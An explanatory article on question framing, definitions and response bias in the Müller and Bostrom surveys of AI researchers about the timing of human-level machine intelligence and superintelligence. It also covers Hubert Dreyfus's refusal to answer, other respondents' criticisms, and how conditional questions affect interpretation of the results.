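# Question framing and response bias in surveys of AI researchers about superintelligence timelines

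## What have surveys asked AI researchers about superintelligence?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of machine intelligence that far exceeds human ability. There is no agreed test for it. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) starts from a tentative definition in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which applies the word to any intellect that thinks far better than people do "in virtually all domains of interest". The usual argument for expecting superintelligence is that if people can build a machine of roughly human ability, that machine might help to build a better one, which might build a better one still, perhaps at an accelerating rate. Predicting when superintelligence will arrive therefore requires estimating when machines will reach roughly the human level and how long it will take to get from there to superintelligence. There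 is no past case from which to estimate either, so people have turned to the opinions of AI researchers.

Surveys have asked AI researchers about superintelligence for more than fifty years. In the early 1970s the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years would pass before computers showed adult human intelligence. He also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would take over human affairs. According to Müller and Bostrom, about half of those who answered this question thought the risk was negligible, and most of the others thought it was substantial.

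Survey designers now usually call the intermediate milestone before superintelligence high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, but the abbreviation has had at least three definitions. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, used it for "human-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can substitute for people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. Müller and Bostrom changed the test to performing "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, set a much stricter test, requiring unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. One person could consistently give very different dates for the three, so a date for HLMI is of little use without the definition behind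 it.

Three survey projects are most relevant here. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, both then at Oxford, polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The research group AI Impacts runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) among authors at leading AI venues. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and 2,778 researchers took part in 2023. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced the panel of the same name (LEAP), which surveys the same experts and forecasters repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers LEAP's eighth wave, which ran in April and May 2026.

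Forecasts have changed a lot since 2012. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI systems able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive during 2027. Tadepalli (2026) replied in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that evidence about automating AI research is not yet evidence about superintelligence, because other bottlenecks may lie between the two. This disagreement is about the second estimate, how long the remaining progress to superintelligence will take, which Müller and Bostrom had asked their experts about fourteen years earlier.

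Reports of these surveys mostly give medians. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, and the mean is the ordinary average. If five people name the years 2030, 2035, 2040, 2050 and 3000, the median is 2040 but the mean is 2231, because the one remote answer raises the mean without changing the median. This makes the median the safer summary for dates, but it can hide disagreement. A median of 50% can come from a group in which everybody thinks the odds of an event are about even, or from a group split between people who are nearly certain it will happen and people who are nearly certain it won't.

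*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists framing effects and selection effects among the weaknesses of expert surveys. A question may require respondents to accept an assumption, such as that HLMI will one day exist. It may also limit the answers they can give. For example, someone asked only for a percentage for the next 30 years cannot answer "in two centuries". And the people who reply may hold different views from those who do not. A larger sample reduces random error but does not correct any of these problems. If everyone receives the same slanted question, the answers will lean the same way however many people respond.

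### The people Müller and Bostrom invited

Müller and Bostrom drew names from four sources and emailed each person a personal link to a one-page online form. They sent a reminder after ten days to those who had not responded, and a final one ten days later.

PT-AI was a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI that Müller organised in Thessaloniki in October 2011. Its 88 participants received the questionnaire in November 2012, and 43 of them (49%) answered. Most did theoretical rather than technical work, and many were critical of large claims about easy progress. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker and long-standing critic of AI who wrote the 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, refused to fill in the form.

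The AGI group came from two linked conferences on artificial general intelligence in Oxford in December 2012. Müller and Bostrom had organised one and hosted the other. They announced the poll at the meeting and sent it out about ten days later, and 72 of the 111 participants (65%) answered. The vast majority did technical work, but they held the particular view that AI research should return from specialised problems to its original aim of general intelligence.

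EETN is the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, a professional body that admits only published researchers. Müller and Bostrom could not get its members' individual addresses, so they wrote to the mailing list in April 2013. Of about 250 members, 26 answered (10%). The last group, TOP100, consisted of the hundred most-cited living authors in AI according to Microsoft Academic Search, a now defunct index of scholarly papers. They were senior, older than the average academic, and many were in the United States. Müller and Bostrom invited them in May 2013, and 29 replied (29%).

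In total, Müller and Bostrom received 170 responses out of 549, or 31%. The number of separate people may be slightly lower, since they counted anyone who belonged to two groups once in each. Of the responses, 107 came from computer science and 20 from philosophy. On a scale from 0 to 9, respondents rated their expertise in technical AI work at 6.26 on average and their expertise on the survey's questions at 5.85.

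Response rates were generally higher in groups that knew the senders better. Müller and Bostrom note that the two conference groups knew who was writing to them, while most people in the other two groups probably did not. EETN and TOP100 received almost two thirds of the invitations but supplied one third of the replies, while the AGI conferences received a fifth of the invitations and supplied 42% of the replies. Figures for "all respondents" therefore largely reflect the opinions of people who had travelled to Oxford because they took general AI seriously.

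Müller and Bostrom warned in their letter to the TOP100 that the results would reflect researchers' actual views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion", and asked recipients to respond "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". Only 29 of the 100 responded, which falls short of that standard. Müller and Bostrom later followed up with some of the people who had not answered and received three more replies.

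### The definition and the four questions

The questionnaire opened with the definition of HLMI. Müller and Bostrom wanted the definition to test behaviour, so that nobody would have to settle what intelligence is. They also wanted to avoid any general notion of "human-level" intelligence, which they found elusive and likely to put people off, and to use a new term, because the familiar ones ("artificial intelligence", "singularity", "artificial general intelligence", "cognitive system") would tie the questionnaire to particular camps and opinions.

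This was sensible, but it only partly worked. Sandberg and Bostrom had used the same abbreviation the year before for "human-level machine intelligence", the notion that Müller and Bostrom now wanted to keep out. The web page was titled "Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence", and Müller and Bostrom told people in the invitation that the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book, whose title begins with "Superintelligence". Even a recipient who had never heard of either man could make a fair guess at what interested them.

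Some respondents found the definition unclear. One expert replied that he or she could not tell what a "typical human" was. In PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, a page of remarks that respondents left on the form, Rolf Pfeifer was unsure what "most human professions" meant, since new professions keep appearing and work as a whole would have changed by the time HLMI arrived. An anonymous respondent noted that the difficulty of the target depends on how professions are counted. If "scientist" is a single profession, machines need to master fewer things than if "nuclear fission researcher" is one of hundreds, and on a generous count they might already have reached the target. Müller and Bostrom later conceded that they should perhaps have specified "most", and whether they meant most professions or the professions that most working people have.

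A further difficulty is that the argument for the step to superintelligence depends on machines that can improve AI. A machine that does most professions as well as a typical person could still be bad at AI research, which is only one profession among many. Another anonymous respondent made a similar point, remarking that a bundle of narrow programs, such as one for medical diagnosis and one for legal work, might satisfy the definition without being generally intelligent. Two respondents could therefore agree completely about the future of technology and still give different answers, because one had in mind such a bundle and the other a machine that can do scientific research.

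After the definition came four questions. Müller and Bostrom kept the number low, and the choices simple, in order to get more replies.

Question 1 asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI. Respondents could tick any number of 17 items. Fourteen were named approaches, from Bayesian nets to whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software). Two covered other methods, known or still unknown, and the last read "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Müller and Bostrom cared little about the particular items, which they called an eclectic mix. They put the question first to "prime" respondents to think about what HLMI would involve before naming a date, hoping this would improve the predictions. They also wanted to see whether respondents who favored a given approach expected HLMI sooner or later than others did.

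It is impossible to tell whether the priming improved anything, because every respondent saw the same list first and there is no unprimed group for comparison. Reading fourteen possible routes in a row might make the goal seem near, or thinking about what each would require might make it seem remote.

Question 2 asked respondents to assume that scientific activity would continue "without major negative disruption" and to give the year by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability that HLMI would exist. For each probability, they could select any year from 2012 to 5000 or tick a box marked "never". Asking for three dates instead of one showed how sure each respondent was. Someone who answers 2030, 2040 and 2050 is fairly sure of the timing, unlike someone who answers 2030, 2100 and "never", even though both see a 10% chance by 2030.

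Question 3 is about superintelligence, although it does not use the word. Respondents were to assume that HLMI "will at some point exist" and estimate how likely it was that "machine intelligence that greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions" would exist within 2 years, and within 30 years, of HLMI's arrival. (The questionnaire that Müller and Bostrom sent out has "any human" where their paper has "every human"; the meaning is presumably the same.) Respondents chose each probability from a drop-down menu that started at 0% and rose in steps of one percentage point. This description and the definition of HLMI both cover most professions, but the standard here is performance well beyond the best human's rather than a typical human's. The definition in Bostrom's book is broader, covering "virtually all domains".

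Grace and colleagues ask about the same periods of 2 and 30 years in ESPAI, but they count from their own version of HLMI, at which machines already beat human workers at every task, and they ask about AI vastly better than humans in all professions. The two surveys therefore have different starting points and end points, which matters when comparing their results.

Question 4 again told respondents to assume that HLMI would exist, and asked how good or bad its overall impact on humanity would be in the long run. They had to divide 100% among five outcomes: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad, with "existential catastrophe" in brackets after the last. The form showed a running total in red, which turned green when the shares added up to 100.

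### The answers

On the tick list, respondents chose cognitive science most often (47.9%), followed by integrated cognitive architectures and algorithms from computational neuroscience (both 42.0%). Artificial neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets, the main ingredients of today's language models, came next with between 35% and 40% each. Nearly 18% ticked the statement that no method would ever contribute. In the AGI group, 46% ticked whole brain emulation, but nobody in the TOP100 did. These choices had no relevant correlation with the dates that respondents went on to give.

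The medians for questions 2 and 3 were as follows.

| Group | Replies | HLMI: year for 10% chance | HLMI: year for 50% | HLMI: year for 90% | Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | Superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 10% | 60% |
| AGI | 72 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 15% | 90% |
| EETN | 26 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 5% | 55% |
| TOP100 | 29 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 5% | 50% |
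| All | 170 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 10% | 75% |

The mean dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of HLMI are 2036, 2081 and 2183, considerably later than the medians. Müller and Bostrom explain that respondents could choose only years from 2012 to 5000, so outliers could only make the means later. The means exclude respondents who ticked "never", of whom there were 2 for the 10% date, 7 for the 50% date and 28 for the 90% date.

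The median probability given to superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI was 10%, and the mean was 19%. For superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI, the median was 75% and the mean was 62%. The 30-year mean is lower than the median because answers could fall much further below 75% than above it. The standard deviation of the 30-year answers was 35 percentage points, compared with about 29 if they had been spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Many answers were therefore towards the two ends of the scale rather than clustered around 75%.

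The two conference groups and the two lists of working researchers differed by only ten years on when HLMI would have an even chance of existing, with answers from 2040 to 2050. They seem to have disagreed more about whether superintelligence would follow within 30 years. Their estimates ranged from 50% to 90%, and the AGI group differed most from the others.

The uneven response rates affect the overall medians, because the largest group has the most influence on the middle of the 170 answers. The overall date of 2040 matches the AGI group's, while the other three groups said 2048 or 2050. The overall 75% is higher than the median of every group but AGI. Averaging the four groups' medians with equal weight gives about 64%. There is no right way to weight a conference in Oxford against a Greek mailing list, but the choice changes the headline figure by about eleven points. The 75% depends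 on how many people in each group responded, which is a weighting nobody chose deliberately.

For question 4, Müller and Bostrom report means rather than medians. On average, respondents assigned a probability of 24% to an extremely good outcome, 28% to a good one, 17% to a neutral one, 13% to a bad one and 18% to an extremely bad one. The groups differed most on the extremely bad outcome, with means of 24% in AGI, 18% in PT-AI, 8% in TOP100 and 6% in EETN.

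### From the tables to the abstract

Most people who encounter this survey read only a sentence or two about it. In their abstract, Müller and Bostrom report an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) "around 2040-2050" and a nine-in-ten chance by 2075. They then write that experts expect systems to "move on to superintelligence in less than 30 years thereafter".

This sentence is a defensible reading of the overall median, since someone who sees a 75% chance of superintelligence within 30 years must expect the chance to reach 50% before then. But it omits the 10% estimate for the 2-year period and gives no percentage for the 30-year one, so a reader cannot tell 75% from 99%. Respondents were told to assume HLMI, yet the word "thereafter" makes HLMI and then superintelligence look like a sequence they predicted themselves. The sentence also attributes the view to "experts" in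 general, although the median in the TOP100 group was 50%, which means that at least half of the most-cited researchers who replied did not think superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI more likely than not.

The next sentence of the abstract has a similar problem. It puts the chance that "this development" turns out bad or extremely bad for humanity at about one in three (13% plus 18%). In context, "this development" reads as the arrival of superintelligence, and the body of the paper reports the results of question 4 under the heading "The impact of superintelligence". But question 4 asked about HLMI. A respondent who expected HLMI and nothing beyond it would have answered about machines that do most jobs as well as a typical person, and the paper counts that answer as an opinion on superintelligence. The groups also differed, which the combined figure does not show. The two bad outcomes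 add up to 35% in PT-AI and 36% in AGI, but 19% in EETN and 21% in TOP100, the two groups Müller and Bostrom class as technical.

Bostrom used the figures in his 2014 book. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online study guide to the book, keeps the percentages, which the paper's abstract omits. It reports that AI researchers "in aggregate" gave superintelligence a 10% chance within two years of "human-level AI" and a 75% chance within 30. Müller and Bostrom had tried to keep the notion of human-level AI away from their respondents, but the guide's summary reintroduces it.

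Müller and Bostrom are more cautious at the end of their paper than at the beginning. They repeat the percentages but recommend "some grains of salt" and stress that they aimed to "gauge the perception" of experts, not to make well-founded predictions. They had already said at the start that AI forecasts are often inaccurate and tend to place advances about 25 years ahead, regardless of when the forecasts are made. The caveat is a fair answer to the objection that experts cannot foresee the 2040s, but not to the objection that the questionnaire, or the selection of people who returned it, distorted the perception it was meant to gauge. A few lines later, they go beyond reporting perceptions and conclude that because the experts think superintelligence is likely within a few decades and quite possibly bad for humanity, there is reason enough to research its impact "before it is too late".

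## Why did Hubert Dreyfus call the questionnaire biased?

Hubert Dreyfus taught philosophy at Berkeley and spent much of his career arguing that AI researchers had misunderstood intelligence. Wikipedia's *Hubert Dreyfus* describes him as a leading interpreter of Edmund Husserl, Maurice Merleau-Ponty and especially Martin Heidegger. All three were phenomenologists, who start from how people experience the world rather than from a theory of what must be happening in their heads. Dreyfus first applied phenomenology to AI in a RAND Corporation report, "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", which Brey (2001) discusses in *Hubert Dreyfus*. According to *Dreyfus on the “Fringe”*, he told researchers in 1965 that they could do nothing "directly" to bring about machines with human-like intelligence, and should instead pursue a symbiosis between people and computers.

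The reaction was hostile. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, replied with *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968), a memo subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies". Four years later Dreyfus thanked Papert and other critical readers for making his own book slower to appear, harder to read and harder to dismiss.

Dreyfus gave the opening keynote at the PT-AI conference in Thessaloniki on 3 October 2011. PT-AI's *Program* (2011) gives its title as "Are we there yet? And is it what we expected?" PT-AI's *Call for Papers* lists Bostrom as an invited speaker, and Müller's *Report for “The Reasoner”* (2011) mentions that Bostrom discussed the consequences of machine superintelligence. Dreyfus received the questionnaire thirteen months after the conference.

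Dreyfus did not fill in the questionnaire, but wrote back that he refused to answer such a biased one. He considered any talk of imminent superintelligence misguided because, in his view, it overlooks the failure of all AI research. He added that "even just formulating such a questionnaire is biased and is a waste of time." Müller and Bostrom print his reply, with his permission, where they discuss whether people who think HLMI is unlikely or a confused idea were less inclined to respond.

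Dreyfus makes four claims: that discussing imminent superintelligence is misguided, that AI research has failed, that merely drawing up such a questionnaire is biased, and that it wastes time. He gives the failure of AI research as his reason for calling the discussion misguided, but he gives no separate reason for calling the questionnaire biased, at least in the part of his comment that Müller and Bostrom print. He does not mention any particular question, and they do not say what the ellipsis replaced, so there is no basis for crediting him with an objection to the 2-year and 30-year periods in question 3.

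The word "imminent" does not describe the questionnaire very well, since respondents could give dates for HLMI as late as the year 5000. Dreyfus was probably reacting to the wider discussion and to the mention of Bostrom's book in the invitation.

### Why Dreyfus thought AI had failed

In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) examined the programs of his day, most of which applied explicit rules to explicit facts. His main objection was that such a program cannot determine which facts matter.

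One of Dreyfus's examples, which the philosopher Charles Taylor elaborated for him, is betting on horses. A program might bet quite well using the horse's age, its past results, the jockey and the competition. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may ride badly because his mother died yesterday. A person who learns such a fact can see that it matters. To do the same, a program would need a store of general knowledge about allergies, grief and much else, and a way to find the relevant facts in it. Labelling the facts does not solve this, since nobody would think to file "people do worse after a bereavement" under horse racing, and the same fact could bear on countless other things. The program would never finish if it checked every stored fact for its effect on the race, but if it skipped some, it would sometimes miss the one that decides the race.

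Dreyfus argued that rules about context run into the same problem. A knife means different things at dinner, in an operating theatre and in a fight, so a program has to identify the situation before it can interpret the knife. But it can identify the situation only from features such as knives, and it needs a wider context to know which features count. That context needs a still wider one, and so on. AI researchers call a closely related difficulty the frame problem, which *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) traces to McCarthy and Hayes, who asked how a machine can deal efficiently with all the facts that an action leaves unchanged.

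Dreyfus thought people escape the regress because they never start from neutral facts. Someone who wants to win a bet on a race already sees the horse, the jockey and the morning's news in terms of what could go wrong. Such purposes come from having a body with needs and from growing up among other people. Skills work in a similar way. A learner driver follows rules slowly and consciously, but eventually the body takes over, and Dreyfus denied that the driver then follows the same rules unconsciously. A person making a skilled movement does not use the equations a physicist may need to describe it. By coping, Dreyfus meant this ongoing mastery of a situation that no fixed list of features defines.

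Dreyfus found evidence for this in chess. In one difficult tournament position, the program MacHack considered 26,000 possibilities in fifteen minutes and found an excellent move. A human player considers perhaps 100 or 200. The difference suggested to him that a good player first "zeroes in" on a promising part of the board and only then works through the alternatives.

None of this shows that AI research will keep failing. To argue that it will, Dreyfus relied on what he called the first step fallacy. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation, complained that whenever researchers got a computer to do something new, they assumed that only technical work remained. He thought that getting a computer to do something a little is a much smaller step than getting it from there to doing it well. Dreyfus thought this was too generous, because he doubted that researchers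 were moving in the right direction at all, and he remarked that by their standard of progress, the first man to climb a tree could claim to be on his way to the moon.

Dreyfus could cite many failed forecasts. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem, and by 1967 neither had happened. Dreyfus also cited a November 1970 report in *Life* magazine that several computer scientists expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to fifteen years, and one at "genius level" a few months after that. In 2012 Müller and Bostrom were therefore asking him about much the same sequence that he had ridiculed forty years before.

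Dreyfus repeated the warning at the Thessaloniki conference. In *Introduction*, a preface to the journal issue with the conference's main papers, Müller (2012) remarks that Dreyfus could simply have said "I told you so" but had updated his argument. According to Müller, the idea of machines surpassing human intelligence is central to both Dreyfus's and Bostrom's papers in that issue. Dreyfus was thus taking part, as an opponent, in a discussion he would soon call misguided.

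This probably explains why he thought the questionnaire was biased simply by existing. Asking for a year makes sense if research is leading to HLMI and only the timing is uncertain. If research isn't leading there, asking for a year is like asking the man in the tree when he expects to land on the moon.

### Had it failed?

In 2012 people in the field disagreed about how much progress AI was making. In comments that PT-AI published, Bart Selman pointed to self-driving cars and IBM's Watson, which had beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and Stuart Russell called current progress rapid. Robert Wenzel, who had been going to conferences since the 1990s, could see no significant progress in that time. Dreyfus's opinion was extreme, but he was not alone in being unimpressed.

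Dreyfus's view of what machines could do is much harder to defend now. In 1972 he sorted intelligent activities into four classes, from rote association to what he called nonformal behaviour. The nonformal class included translating natural languages, solving open-ended problems and recognising varied or distorted patterns. In his table, he wrote "None" for the kind of program that could do these things. At the end of 2026, AI systems translate and write ordinary prose, make sense of vague requests, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have solved famous open problems in mathematics. Both of Simon's predictions have come true, though decades late. Dreyfus was right that the forecasters of his day were far too hasty, but he underestimated how far the machines would get.

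Dreyfus's defenders can point out that he was attacking a particular kind of AI. In an essay with his brother Stuart, he distinguished a school of AI that used logic from one that used statistics and saw itself as an idealised form of neuroscience. Today's language models descend from the statistical school. They learn from vast amounts of text rather than from a labelled store of facts, and the failure of hand-written rules to achieve anything comparable is roughly what Dreyfus predicted. In 1972 he allowed that the brain might resemble a large network of randomly connected neurons, which a computer could simulate, though he denied that this would be AI in the sense meant by the researchers he was criticising.

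But this defence does not work for Dreyfus's 2012 reply. He had also argued in his book that digital storage could probably never cope with everything people know, and that a digital machine could not simulate the shifting human needs that make facts relevant. These arguments apply to neural networks too, since they run on digital machines. His reply also wrote of the failure of all work in AI, without an exception for networks.

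*The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) offers a different defence. It accepts that transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, appear to have solved the mechanical problem that Dreyfus identified. A transformer represents each piece of text as a list of numbers and multiplies these lists together, using an operation called the dot product, to score how relevant one piece is to another. The paper objects that the transformer calculates relevance without caring about anything. On this view, a model can handle uncertainty, which a probability can express, but not ambiguity, which requires judgement from someone with something at stake.

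That may be a good account of what machines lack, but it has little bearing on the survey because Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI by performance. A machine that treats patients as well as a typical doctor meets their standard for that profession, whether or not it cares if the patients live. The lack of care would matter to the forecast only if it made the machine's work worse.

The logical point about first steps still holds, since success at one task does not prove that there is a path to every other. Tadepalli gave a similar caution in reply to the 2027 forecasts. But Dreyfus needed a long run of failures to show that the whole discussion was misguided, and even in 2012 they could not, because failures do not prove that a path is closed. In the preface to Dreyfus's book, the computer scientist Anthony Oettinger had written that new evidence, including evidence from AI itself, might one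 day confirm or destroy either side's position. Much of that evidence has now come in, and most of it goes against Dreyfus.

### The charge of bias

Whether the questionnaire was biased does not depend on whether Dreyfus was right about AI. A survey of opinion is biased if it misreports what people think, even if those people are wrong. Suppose a pollster in 1955 had asked engineers only for the year in which someone would first walk on the moon. Someone did so in 1969, but the poll would still have misrepresented any engineer who thought it would never happen.

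On this narrower question Müller and Bostrom have a strong reply, because their form was different from the pollster's. Dreyfus could have ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim" in question 1, ticked "never" three times in question 2, and entered 0% twice in question 3. That would have taken a few minutes, and the optional comment box gave him up to 250 words for his reasons. The letter to the TOP100 shows that the senders wanted answers from sceptics too. It is hard to see how a researcher could find out how many people agree with Dreyfus without asking them. If drawing up the questions is already biased, then so is every poll on whether AI will succeed, including one that a sceptic designs.

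The reply works best for the first two questions. In questions 3 and 4, respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist, and a sceptic who enters 0% under that assumption has not said the same thing as one who ticks "never" (another respondent, Tom Ziemke, objected to this). Question 4 had no option for rejecting the assumption. The charge of bias therefore has some merit, but Dreyfus did not explain it, and it concerns the wording of half the questions rather than the decision to ask them.

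Dreyfus's own book is a good argument against his complaint about wasting time. He could not have shown that AI researchers had been too optimistic if Simon, Gelernter, Minsky and others had not put their expectations on record. A critic who thinks a whole field is deceiving itself needs a dated list of its members' forecasts. A systematic survey provides this better than a handful of quotations, which may come from the boldest researchers.

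Müller reports that the philosopher James Moor, in the conference's last keynote, answered the first step fallacy with a "last step fallacy". This is the mistake of refusing to begin on the ethics of robots because nobody knows whether fully responsible artificial agents will ever exist. Moor was not talking about surveys, but the same reasoning applies to them. Uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible is a reason to distrust the dates respondents give, but it doesn't justify refusing to ask what they expect.

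### Critics who filled in the form

Several respondents answered the questions and then complained about them in the comment box. Müller and Bostrom write that a number of comments were about the difficulty of formulating good questions, and far fewer were about the difficulty of predicting. These complaints are more useful than Dreyfus's reply for judging the questionnaire because most of them are specific.

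J. Mark Bishop, who cites Dreyfus and John Searle, another philosophical critic of AI, came closest to Dreyfus. He made Dreyfus's argument about context but was willing to express it in his answers. Bishop thought question 1 was ill-formed because the definition of HLMI does not specify what a profession is. He also made a distinction missing from the form, between machines matching people in several separate, tightly defined fields and one machine matching them in most fields at once. Someone might expect the first by a certain year and still deny that the second will happen. Bishop argued that the second would require an overall understanding, not just a collection of narrow systems, and he could not seriously imagine an algorithm producing it. He therefore felt forced to answer "never" to question 2 and zero to question 3, even though he accepted that machines might reach or exceed human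 level in limited domains.

Bishop also had reservations about who was receiving the questionnaire. He suspected that the results would be too optimistic unless the sample included a broad range of engineers and technologists who actually work in AI. This concern is unrelated to Dreyfus's objection, and even someone who firmly believes in HLMI could share it.

Bridget Cooper's comment also resembles Dreyfus's reply and is nearly as unspecific. She was unsure of the value of "all this guessing" and found the questions full of assumptions, but didn't list them. She wanted researchers to get the fundamentals right first, such as how learning happens. She doubted that a machine could learn much once it was better than people, since in her view people learn only from others. She also thought machines were much less likely to take over professions in which women predominate. This last point matters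 for the definition of HLMI, because a forecaster who takes "most human professions" to mean jobs like engineering may give an earlier date than one who thinks of nursing.

Rolf Pfeifer, who is known for arguing that intelligence depends on having a body, had also been a keynote speaker in Thessaloniki. Unlike Dreyfus, he did not refuse the questionnaire, and he called the issues fun to think about. Besides his doubts about what "most human professions" covers, he asked whether the question was only about performance, and how to treat professions that humans do not practise. He found it extremely hard to give answers that went beyond guessing, especially when the questions were fuzzy. Dreyfus thought the questionnaire was pointless because he was sure of the answer, whereas Pfeifer struggled with it because he had no good way to arrive at one.

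Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training machines by reward), was as blunt as Dreyfus, and wrote that the questions "invite us not to think carefully". But his three objections are different from Dreyfus's, and none of them implies that superintelligence is impossible or remote. The first is that the questions seem to compare machines with people who have no technological enhancement. If people use AI to extend their own abilities, the human standard in question 3 rises as machines improve, and a machine that far outperforms everyone alive today might not greatly surpass everyone alive then. The second is that question 4 treats the "impact on humanity" as a single quantity, although people differ about what is good and bad. The third is that question 4 gives no baseline, so one respondent may compare a future with HLMI to the present and another to a future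 without HLMI.

Pei Wang, who works on artificial general intelligence, believed, unlike Dreyfus, that general AI is achievable, but he objected to measuring it by human jobs. He identified intelligence with general principles, such as adapting to experience, rather than with the ability to solve particular problems. Because a machine's experience will be very different from a person's, he expected the two to solve different problems and to resemble each other only at a more abstract level. Such a machine would not necessarily match or surpass humans in most professions. Someone with this view could therefore give a low probability in question 3 while being confident that AI will succeed, and that answer would look the same as a sceptic's in Müller and Bostrom's table.

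Other respondents thought the questionnaire left things out. Claudius Gros wrote that it covered how machines process information but not what would motivate them, and that nobody can judge the impact of human-level AI without some idea of what it will do with its time. Roman Yampolskiy considered the date of HLMI irrelevant because only its impact matters, and Tijn van der Zant wanted a question about which research would make a good outcome more likely. Caspar Bowden asked whether the definition requires robots, since software alone could do the job of an ordinary accountant but not of a tennis player. One anonymous respondent found it very difficult to choose between numbers such as 90% and 97%, and would have preferred "high" and "very high".

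A few commenters shared Dreyfus's doubts about the survey as a whole. Mate Toth thought progress was too non-linear to predict, which made the questions "kind of meaningless". An anonymous respondent wrote that AI would go nowhere worthwhile until researchers took Dreyfus's objections into account. Benjamin Kuipers, who still found AI promising, made a better case for caution than Dreyfus did. He observed that the mathematician David Hilbert's hope of mechanising mathematics looked plausible in 1900 but not by 1935, because Kurt Gödel had found an obstacle that nobody was looking for. Kuipers used this as an example of an unexpected barrier, though he did not think Gödel's theorem itself was an obstacle to AI. He considered such unknowns the most important factor in judging when HLMI might arrive.

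## What happens when a question tells people to assume human-level AI?

The cognitive scientist Tom Ziemke also used the comment box, and he made the clearest objection to questions 3 and 4. On PT-AI's page of remarks, he says the questions mostly suit respondents who think HLMI is possible, which not everybody does. He wanted question 1 to include an answer such as "I doubt that the aim will ever be achieved", and perhaps a stronger one for people who are convinced it never will be. He also found it odd that questions 3 and 4 force non-believers to assume that HLMI will exist, and asked whether this would make the answers very difficult to interpret.

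How much this matters depends partly on how many respondents thought HLMI would never exist. In question 1, 17.8% of respondents, or about 30 people, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". They then faced two questions that assumed HLMI would exist, so they seem to be the people Ziemke had in mind. But only 7 of all the respondents ticked "never" for the date at which HLMI would have an even chance of existing, so at least 23 of the 30 must have named a year or left the answer blank. Naming a year makes little sense for someone who thinks nothing will ever contribute to HLMI.

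Some of the 17.8% who ticked this statement may have misread it. Most of the other items on the list name one approach each, so a respondent could take this one to mean that no single method would be enough. David Weinbaum wrote almost exactly that in his comment, though nobody outside the project can tell which boxes he ticked. The 17.8% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of non-believers, which may be much lower.

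Each person's full set of answers would settle the question. Müller and Bostrom write that the conference website provides the raw data, but PT-AI's results page has only summary tables, and a current PT-AI page on the poll does little more than cite the paper. We can still calculate how much these 30 people could have shifted the mean probability for superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI, which was 62%. Assuming everyone answered, the other 140 averaged about 75% if all 30 entered 0%, and about 54% if all 30 entered 100%. The assumption of HLMI could therefore have made the published mean either too low or too high.

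### Why ask a conditional question?

Müller and Bostrom had a good reason to make question 3 conditional on HLMI. A forecast of superintelligence combines an opinion about whether HLMI will come with an opinion about what will follow if it does. Two people can disagree completely about the first and agree about the second, and a conditional question reveals this. Similarly, an engineer can estimate how long floodwater would take to reach a town if the dam above it failed, without predicting that the dam will fail.

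Question 3 begins "Assume for the purpose of this question", which asks respondents to suppose that HLMI will exist, not to agree that it will. This differs from a loaded question such as "How will you earn a living once HLMI has taken your job?", which respondents cannot answer directly without conceding that HLMI will take their jobs.

The conditional probability of B given A is the probability that both happen, divided by the probability that A happens:

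P(B given A) = P(A and B) ÷ P(A)

Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives the rule that matters for reading these surveys:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that HLMI will ever exist, and a 75% chance that superintelligence will follow within 30 years if it does. Her probability that both will happen is 0.20 × 0.75, or 15%. The remaining 85% consists of an 80% chance that HLMI never arrives and a 5% chance that it arrives but superintelligence takes more than 30 years to follow or never does.

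Suppose her colleague is 95% sure that HLMI will come and thinks there is a 75% chance of superintelligence within 30 years of it. His probability that both will happen is about 71%, but he and she both enter 75% on the form. If an article reported that "experts see a 75% chance of superintelligence within 30 years", the figure would be close to his probability that both will happen but five times hers. The article would also get the dates wrong for both of them, since their 30 years start when HLMI arrives, not when the article is published.

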